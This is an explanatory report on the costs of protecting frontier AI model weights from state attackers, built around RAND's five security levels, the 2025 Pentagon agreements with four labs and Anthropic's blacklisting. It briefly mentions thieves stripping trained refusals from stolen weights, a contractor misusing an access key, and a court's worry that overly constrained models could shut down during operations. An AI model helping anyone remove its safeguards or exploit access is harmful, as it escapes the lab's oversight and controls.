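# Frontier AI defense contracts and the cost of protecting model weights from state attackers

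## Model weights, security levels and the question of who pays

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies, or labs, build them, and their customers include governments. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to four of these companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A rival government that wants such a model can try to copy a finished one from a lab's computers instead of training its own. Labs can guard against this, but security that would hold against the most capable states is expensive and slows their work. Defense agencies pay for the models and have their own reasons to keep them from rivals, so contract income looks like a natural way to fund the protection.

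### What a thief takes

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which is its structure, and weights, which are a very long list of numbers. During training, the lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the outputs. The weights contain what the model has learned, and for a frontier model they fill terabytes of storage.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the main public study of how to protect model weights from theft. RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, interviewed 32 experts from labs, government and the security industry for it. The study concentrates on weights because they are the end product of the data, research and computing power that make AI development expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models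 from 2023. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

The thief also escapes the lab's controls. Ordinary customers send their requests to the lab's servers, where the lab can filter them, keep records and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines. The copy keeps the refusals that the lab trained into the model, but the thief can remove them with further training. The lab also cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, and cited press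 reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how stealing weights differs from misusing an account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models for work they had not been assigned. They had access to Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, revoking a key would not have stopped them from using the model.

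A lab that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the knowledge of how to make the next set. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, examines the techniques and know-how behind the models. These are held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of them can leak in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard, since a lab can keep them in a few places and watch for transfers of terabytes of data.

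### Five levels of protection

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from unpatched software and cracked passwords to bribery, spies who apply for jobs, and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class, and placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

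RAND defined each class of attacker by its people, time and money, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions in 2026. The table shows the upper end of each class.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
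| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but starts with access | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

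The cost of SL5 security depends on the attacker it must stop. RAND had in mind an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years on a single target with up to $1 billion to spend. Besides hackers, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* includes saboteurs, surveillance specialists, logistics staff and human intelligence agents. A state supports them with infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

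The $1 billion is what the attacker can spend on the operation, not an estimate of what the defender must spend. It also understates the attacker's means. RAND pointed out that states build hacking tools once and use them many times, so each further attack costs them much less than the tools did. To show the scale of state hacking, RAND cited 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011 and testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

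SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but they differ in how much priority the state gives the operation. RAND defines SL4 operations as those the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. An SL5 operation is one of the few that such a state cares about most. The SL5 attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of the SL4 attacker.

Higher security levels also use different kinds of defenses. At SL4, for example, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so even an intruder who is already inside can extract terabytes only slowly. At SL5, the stored weights are kept on a network with no outside connection.

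RAND also worded its claims about SL4 and SL5 differently. It said an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers. The experts disagreed sharply. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Much of the spending on SL5 is unnecessary if the first group is right, and it buys less protection than RAND's wording suggests if the second group is right.

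In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to achieve it. Later work includes *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft intended to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

RAND did not specify which security level a given lab should have. Sella Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that even a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. The case for SL5 therefore depends on how badly such a state is judged to want the weights, which becomes easier to judge as the models become more useful.

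### Where the labs stand

RAND did not intend its levels as a compliance regime, and a lab's rating is a judgment, often made by outsiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest judgments, which come from a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026. Two people familiar with security reviews told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at that level.

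Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some merit, since an outsider can miss defenses that a company doesn't disclose. But according to Faisal, Anthropic itself said in an August 2026 risk report that its security for its more capable models was insufficient. It also said that sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws were outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the standard. SL3 requires protection against insiders as well as criminals, and RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic's exclusion extends to such people, that alone would keep the company from fully meeting SL3.

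The public evidence is thinner for the other two companies with 2025 agreements. The essay *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, claims to have implemented SL2, and finds this credible although DeepMind gave no supporting detail. xAI has claimed that its safeguards would stop a motivated non-state thief, which would be something like SL3. The essay calls this very implausible. These verdicts are one writer's informal guesses and may be out of date. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter, informally puts the frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3.

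None of these assessments, formal or informal, puts a lab at SL4. The strongest attacker in the SL3 class is a team of ten with $1 million, while the SL5 attacker has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

States mount serious operations against well-defended targets. On the same day as the *Financial Times* report, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers with ties to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the attackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets its users target several organizations. In 2024, RAND profiled attackers by team size and budget. If software now does part of the work, a team of a given size can attempt more than those profiles suggest.

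### Could defense buyers pay for it?

Defense agencies buy these models. Could what they pay cover protection at SL5? For the answer to be yes, four premises have to hold.

1. The money arrives. The $200 million in each 2025 agreement is a ceiling, the most that the government may spend. A ceiling does not oblige the government to spend anything, so a lab's actual income could be much smaller.

2. The lab is free to spend the money on security. A customer pays for work, and the work uses up engineers' time and computing power. Only what remains after those direct costs is available for other purposes, unless the contract itself pays for security.

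3. The amount is large enough. The right comparison is with the extra cost of SL5, beyond what the lab would spend on buildings, chips and staff in any case. Timing matters as well, because guards, staff vetting and monitoring cost money every year, and an agreement ends. This premise can also be partly true: a sum too small for SL5 might still help a lab from SL3 towards SL4.

4. The lab would spend the money that way. A dollar from a defense agency can just as well go to training the next model, and a lab in a race with others has reason to put it there. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the labs' security budgets do not match their own warnings about risk, as Faisal reports. There is also a cost that no payment removes. Rosen's remedies, as Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports them,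 are isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less employee access to sensitive information, and these could slow the development of new models.

If any of the four premises fails outright, contract revenue does not pay for SL5. The contracts could still matter for security, because a defense agency could refuse to buy from a lab with weak protection or supply things that a lab cannot buy elsewhere. Rosen argued that the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, neither of which depends on how much a contract pays.

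## What the 2025 defense awards promised and what was obligated

Each of the 2025 agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, but at signing the Department of Defense legally committed only about $2 million to each company. It could add more later, but it is harder to establish whether it did, because the public records are incomplete and some of the newer agreements concern classified work.

### Ceiling, obligation and outlay

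A government agreement's ceiling is easy to confuse with its obligations and outlays. Obligations are money the government has legally committed. An agency can start with a small obligation and add to it over time, up to the ceiling. Outlays are money the government has paid. A company that does the agreed work can count on the obligated amount, but it has no claim on the rest of the ceiling.

OpenAI's agreement, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, was the earliest of the four. The Department's June 2025 award notice gave it "a value of $200,000,000", which is the ceiling, and listed an obligation of $1,999,998 from fiscal 2025 research and development funds. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the agreement's page in a database of federal contracts, reproduces the notice and listed the obligation as $1,999,999 when it last changed on 31 March 2026.

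HigherGov lists obligations but not outlays, the payments actually made. USAspending.gov, the government's official spending site, reports outlays, but agencies often leave agreements of this type off it. The obligation still sets an upper limit on payments, because the government cannot lawfully pay out money it has not obligated. If the record was complete, OpenAI had received at most $1,999,999 under this agreement more than nine months after signing.

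The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. When it announced the ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July 2025, it said each of the four had a $200 million ceiling (CDAO 2025). Trade press headlines such as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* left out the ceiling, but the Breaking Defense article explains that the Department would spend the full $800 million only if CDAO exercised all its options on all four contracts, "which isn't guaranteed".

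### How a fixed-amount prototype agreement pays

The Department classed each award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". Other transaction agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the Department's use of them in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The agency and the company begin with a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms instead of starting from standard clauses. This attracts companies that avoid government work because of its accounting systems, slow awards and demands over intellectual property.

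The same freedom can weaken oversight of costs, as GAO warned. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how contractors assign costs to contracts. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how much of a payment a lab has left after paying for the work.

A prototype, in the legal sense, can be a proof of concept, a model or a new use of commercial technology for defense. The Department may use this type of agreement only if at least one of four conditions holds:

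- at least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry and government share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, one that does not usually do business with the federal government, though GAO counts Microsoft as one in its list of the largest recipients. HigherGov lists significant participation by a nontraditional contractor in OpenAI's agreement and no funding from outside the government. OpenAI thus seems to have qualified for the agreement as a nontraditional contractor, with no sign that it had to match the Department's money.

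Under a fixed-amount agreement, the government pays sums that the parties set in advance, normally as the company completes agreed milestones, whatever the work costs. The company bears any overrun and keeps any savings. The government does not separately reimburse company-wide security costs, so a lab that wants a defense customer to contribute to them has to include that contribution in its price.

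If the Department awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production award without a new competition. HigherGov lists all four agreements as competed. The $2 million could therefore lead to much larger purchases, which would be a good reason for a lab to accept it. But production awards are not automatic. In fiscal 2024 the Department obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements and $2 billion through production agreements of the same legal type. GAO found that the Department did not systematically track how many prototypes led to ordinary production contracts, so it is not known how often the larger purchase follows.

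### The four awards

The figures for the July awards come from the HigherGov records *HQ08832590013* on Google, *HQ08832590014* on Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* on a company called AIQ Phase LLC. The last is almost certainly xAI's agreement, although xAI's name does not appear in the record. CDAO named only four companies, the agreement numbers run in sequence, and the other three numbers belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

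| Recipient | Award | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Term | Record last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 16 June 2025 to 15 June 2026, later extended to 15 June 2027 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google Public Sector LLC | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic PBC | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |
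| AIQ Phase LLC (apparently xAI) | July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | 15 August 2025 |

The Department obligated $7,999,992 across the four awards, about 1% of their combined $800 million ceiling.

OpenAI's award initially looked firmer than this. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* called it a "stark contrast" to the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which often spread a large headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. The award looked different because the Department expected OpenAI to finish by July 2026, and spending $200 million by then would have required large obligations within months. But according to the March 2026 record, the end date had been extended by a year and the obligation was still 1% of the ceiling, much like the contracts Breaking Defense had contrasted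 it with.

The older records for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase describe the agreements one month after signing, so they cannot show whether the Department added money later. Only OpenAI's record contains any evidence of what happened after the summer of 2025.

### Why a database can show $2 million

HigherGov describes OpenAI's agreement as "worth up to $1,999,999" and "100% Funded", but the same page includes the notice listing its value as $200 million.

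Federal contract records have separate entries for the money obligated so far, the current value of the award and its potential value, which normally includes options that the government has not yet exercised. In all four records, these three entries show the same figure of about $2 million, and the $200 million appears only in the text of the award notice. The contracting office evidently entered only the funded part of each agreement. This may just be how it recorded the awards, or the parties may not yet have defined and priced the work that would use up the other $198 million. The Department later added deliverables by amendment, which fits the second explanation.

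"100% Funded" therefore means that the Department has obligated all of the $2 million in the record, not that $200 million is available to the company. The four awards total $800 million by their announced values but $8 million by the potential values in the database.

### What the released contract papers show

More detail came out in September 2026 through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The news site The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the government released more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the pages, many of which are heavily redacted.

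The papers show that the Department was buying a good deal of the labs' time as well as their software. Besides building prototypes and giving access to their best models, the companies agreed to:

- comment on the Department's plans for adopting AI;
- brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading;
- give training seminars;
- take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations;
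- forecast the risks of coming models.

Google was also to brief the Department on how adversaries use AI. Under an amended agreement dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help staff use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. This work requires skilled people whom a lab could otherwise employ on its own products or security.

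The Intercept reports an upper limit of $200 million in payments to each company, but no payment schedule and no price for any milestone or deliverable. New versions of the contracts listed additional deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The released text of one OpenAI amendment, labelled P00003, may not be the signed version. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the text called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely decline a request. OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the released text was an earlier draft. OpenAI and the Department signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 agreeing to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed the released text as the signed version, then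 withdrew the confirmation and promised to supply the correct document but gave no date. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is labelled a draft. If the government did release a draft by mistake, the signed version could differ in other ways too, including in its financial terms.

None of the provisions that The Intercept describes requires a company to protect its model weights. They cover what the labs will build, teach and share. The government redacted all of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The heading suggests that the section covers supervision of how the military uses the system, but the public can't confirm this. So much of the four agreements is redacted that any of them could contain an undisclosed security requirement.

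One provision bears on security at no cost to the labs. The Department may brief the companies on its missions and on threats, to inform how they develop and release their technology. A lab could learn something from these briefings about the states that want its weights, although the papers describe them as help with products.

### What the public records could miss

The Department itself published the amounts obligated at signing, so those figures are reliable. There is weaker support for the claim that little money has followed, because it depends on databases with known gaps.

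Delay is the simplest of these. Defense contract data reach the public about 90 days late, according to GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*. This could hide a recent obligation, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's record from March 2026 shows no real increase for the second half of 2025. The Department may, however, have added money under either of the two February amendments and entered it later, since the record last changed about a month after the second amendment.

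The official spending site, USAspending.gov, is also incomplete. In *Federal Information Transparency*, testimony to the Senate, GAO official Arkin (2026) identified $77.5 billion in Defense other transaction agreements from fiscal 2021 through 2025 that were missing from the site. The Department had reported them on SAM.gov, a separate government site for contract data. The law that created USAspending.gov does not say whether these agreements belong on it, and the two agencies responsible disagree. The Treasury believes agencies should not report them there, while the White House budget office advises reporting them according to the kind of funding they most resemble. A search on USAspending.gov that finds no awards to a lab is therefore not evidence that the lab received nothing. The gap mainly obscures outlays, since HigherGov lists the obligations for all four agreements.

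The contract data have also become harder to use. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that in February 2026 the older public database began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account to see the records. Poulson also found two false entries for $1 subawards to OpenAI, payments supposedly made through another contractor, which a security researcher had inserted to show that it was possible. Those entries do not affect the $1,999,998 figures, which match the Department's own notices.

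A lab can also receive money under a separate agreement. Poulson's main finding, for example, was that US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, hired OpenAI in October 2025 to provide training on AI platforms. The one-year agreement is worth $3.5 million, and HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that the Department obligated all of it. The Department therefore committed more money to OpenAI under this little-noticed agreement than under the one that made headlines. Production awards that follow a successful prototype could also appear under new numbers, in which case the original record would not include them.

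Some payments may not appear under a lab's name. According to CDAO's announcement, military staff already used commercial AI models through other systems, including the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, and an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage. When the Department pays the operator of such a system and the operator pays the lab, only the operator appears in the public record.

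Classified work is the hardest to assess because classified spending does not appear in public databases. In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. The eight included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but not Anthropic. Two months later, in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Department had released "virtually no details" of the terms and asked for the full contract language with each company. Until the Department publishes that language, outsiders cannot rule out large payments under these agreements.

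For these reasons, the records are a poor guide to a lab's total defense income. They are a better guide to the four CDAO agreements, where only large gaps in the records would change the conclusion. To reach even a tenth of the agreements' combined ceilings, the Department would have had to obligate $72 million beyond the $8 million it announced.

### How the gap compares with other federal AI contracts

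Federal AI contracts commonly have ceilings far above the amounts obligated. The best-known count comes from a study by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, published on 18 May 2026 by Brookings, a Washington research institute. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports $7.2 billion obligated and $91.8 billion in potential value across 1,743 federal AI contracts, so the government had committed about 8 cents of each potential dollar. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of the potential value, so the ratio largely describes how that one department buys AI.

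The gap between the contracts' potential value and the money obligated seems to have widened since 2024. The same source puts 2024 obligations at $675 million of a potential $4.6 billion, or about 15%. A later Brookings article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, gives the 2024 obligations as $355 million, which would put the share at about 8% in both years. But the article also repeats the finding that obligations rose by 966%, which is consistent only with the $675 million figure.

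Much of the gap comes from the type of contract. Dawson and colleagues found that cost-based contracts and contracts that depend on later orders make up most of the potential value. Under the order-based contracts, the agency commits money as it places each order and can stop if it loses interest. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Morrow (2026) quotes Dawson, who calls this an "experimental phase" and expects more to come if the smaller contracts yield useful insights. On that view, a small first obligation is a trial, and a lab that does well could earn much more.

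A trial can also lead to a large award that is later cut, as happened with the Army's augmented-reality headset. The Army gave Microsoft a 10-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. After technical problems and delays, it reduced the program and the award's value and planned a new competition for the next version. GAO reported that the Department obligated $1.7 billion to Microsoft across all its other transaction agreements with the company from fiscal 2021 through 2024. Even if all of it had gone to the headset, that would be about 8% of the original ceiling.

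The labs' 1% is low even compared with the government-wide rate of 8%, at which each of the four labs would have had about $16 million in obligations. The comparison is not quite fair to the Department, because Dawson and colleagues combined contracts of different ages, many of which had had time to accumulate orders, while the figures for Google, Anthropic and xAI date from a month after signing. OpenAI's contract is a better comparison because it had run for nine months, and its share was still 1%.

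## Other defense income and its share of the labs' business

The 2025 awards are a poor measure of what the Department of Defense pays for frontier models. The best evidence comes from a dispute in early 2026, when the Department cut off Anthropic and the company sued. On 9 March, Anthropic's executives described the company's likely losses in court filings, Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from work for the Department alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

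"Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million a year. That is a hundred times what the Department obligated to Anthropic at signing, and it equals the full two-year ceiling of the 2025 agreement.

Rao had a reason to choose a high figure, since Anthropic wanted to show the court that it would suffer serious harm. The figure is also a forecast and may include contracts that Anthropic only hoped to win. But lying in a court declaration risks prosecution, and this is the best public figure for any lab's total defense business. If it is roughly right, most of the money must have come, or would have come, from outside the 2025 agreement.

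### Agreements for classified networks

The classified-network agreements of 1 May 2026 are with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Oracle is the eighth company in Warren's letter.

The Department disclosed no values, and it is unclear which products the agreements cover. Reflection had not released a model when it signed, so its agreement is very unlikely to have been an order for a finished one. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle mainly sell chips, cloud services or software, so even a published total for all eight companies would overstate what the labs earn.

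The Department reported that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, and had sent tens of millions of prompts in five months, or between 8 and 76 prompts per person. The income from this depends almost entirely on how the Department pays. At $20 per person per month, a common price for an individual subscription, 1.3 million users would bring in $312 million a year for all the suppliers together. At five cents a prompt, the same five months would have brought in between $500,000 and $5 million. Both prices are illustrations, and the true price could be lower, since several labs offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar or less in 2025.

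The other direct awards on record are small. US Cyber Command's $3.5 million training agreement with OpenAI was due to end on 15 October 2026, and HigherGov lists no option to extend it. According to HigherGov, the Air Force ordered up to $7.6 million of Google cloud services over about three years in January 2026 and had obligated $1.0 million of that. The order covers classified and unclassified cloud services and support in general, so the share for AI models is unknown.

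### Sales through cloud providers and contractors

Cloud providers and contractors that supply a lab's model to defense agencies keep part of what the agencies pay. A contractor such as Palantir, the defense software company behind the Maven Smart System, sells a system whose price covers its software, its engineers, computing power and the model. The lab receives only the part for the model, and less than that if the contractor gets the model through a cloud provider.

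Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue from all customers comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Google sells its own models on its own cloud, so it can keep both the model developer's and the cloud provider's share of the price.

Indirect sales probably explain much of the gap between Rao's figure and the 2025 obligation. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the company's technology was deeply embedded in the systems of the military and its major vendors. A supplier in that position could plausibly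 earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even if its direct agreement had paid almost nothing.

### Defense income against total revenue and spending

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A year earlier it was $1,382 million. Operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $190 million a day. The $200 million ceiling of the 2025 agreement would therefore have covered little more than one day of expenses.

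In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue and about $34.5 billion in operating expenses. If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, full-year revenue will be about $50 billion and expenses about $52 billion. Rao's "hundreds of millions" could mean anything from $200 million to $900 million, or 0.4% to 1.8% of that full-year revenue.

The share looked larger when Rao made the projection. In February, press reports put Anthropic on track for at least $18 billion in revenue for the year, and the same range would have been 1% to 5% of that. Sales to other customers then grew so fast that the share would have fallen even if defense work had not shrunk.

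OpenAI has filed for a public offering only confidentially, and its latest available accounts are for 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives revenue of $13 billion and spending of $34 billion, based on figures that the *Financial Times* obtained. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) gives a fuller breakdown, including $19.2 billion for research and development and total payments of $17.2 billion to Microsoft.

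The known direct obligations to OpenAI total about $5.5 million, from the 2025 award and the Cyber Command agreement. An upper limit on defense's share of OpenAI's business would assume that the company took over all of Anthropic's defense work at the top of Rao's range. This surely overstates the share, because the Department divided that work among several suppliers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
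| Defense income per year | $200 million to $900 million, before the dispute | $5.5 million to $900 million |
| Total revenue | About $50 billion (2026, projected from nine months) | $13.1 billion (2025) |
| Total spending | About $52 billion (2026, projected from nine months) | $34.0 billion (2025) |
| Defense share of revenue | 0.4% to 1.8% | 0.04% to 6.9% |
| Defense share of spending | 0.4% to 1.7% | 0.02% to 2.6% |

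The range for defense income's share of OpenAI's revenue is wide because the low end omits indirect and classified sales, while the high end assumes OpenAI won everything it could have. The high end also divides possible 2026 defense income by 2025 revenue, which overstates the share if OpenAI has grown since.

A similar calculation would mean less for Google and xAI because both belong to much larger businesses that could pay for security from other income. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so even $900 million from defense would be about 0.2% of the total. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, roughly 600 times the ceiling of Google's 2025 defense agreement. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.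 The known direct obligations are about $2 million for xAI and $3 million for Google, including the Air Force cloud order. Either could also have gained some of the work Anthropic lost.

On these figures, defense is a small part of the business at all four companies. A few hundred million dollars a year would still be a useful sum if a lab could rely on getting it, but the 2025 obligations suggest far less.

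### How Anthropic lost its defense business

Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department had agreed to these limits, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

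On 27 February President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's technology across the government, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products it considers a danger to its systems, and the government had never before used it against an American company. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose" but said its agreement contained the same two limits, and that Anthropic's $200 million contract had been canceled.

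Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March, ten days after the meeting with Amodei, the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and in any case within 180 days.

Anthropic asked the courts to lift the designation and make agencies withdraw the orders based on it. Hegseth had made the designation under two different laws, so the case split in two, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

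On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Whatever one thinks of how Hegseth handled the dispute, a military that depends on a supplier has good reason to worry about this. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

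Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the surviving designation keeps the Department and its contractors from using Claude in the Department's information systems.

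Removing the models took longer than canceling the contract. On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Palantir work had moved months earlier. SiliconANGLE mentions reports in May that the Department was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the ban. A model built into military systems can therefore stay in use for months after a dispute begins, and some income may continue with it, but half a year is short compared with the life of a secure data center.

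### Could a more cooperative lab count on the money?

Arguably, the dispute is weak evidence about other labs. Anthropic turned down the Department's terms and lost its work, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted terms and gained work. A lab that keeps a good relationship with its customer may keep its income for many years, as large defense contractors do.

But Anthropic had also accepted terms, and the Department changed its demands about seven months into a two-year agreement. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI's main remedy if the government breaks its promises is to leave the contract. Leaving might protect OpenAI's principles, but it would also end the income.

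The court ruling adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but the Computer and Communications Industry Association takes a similar view. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) contends that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

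A lab could also lose work without any dispute. Michael wants the Department to have several models because the leading one changes every month or even every week. Having several would let the Department move work away from any lab whose newest model disappoints, so a lab's defense income would depend on how its models compare with its competitors' models.

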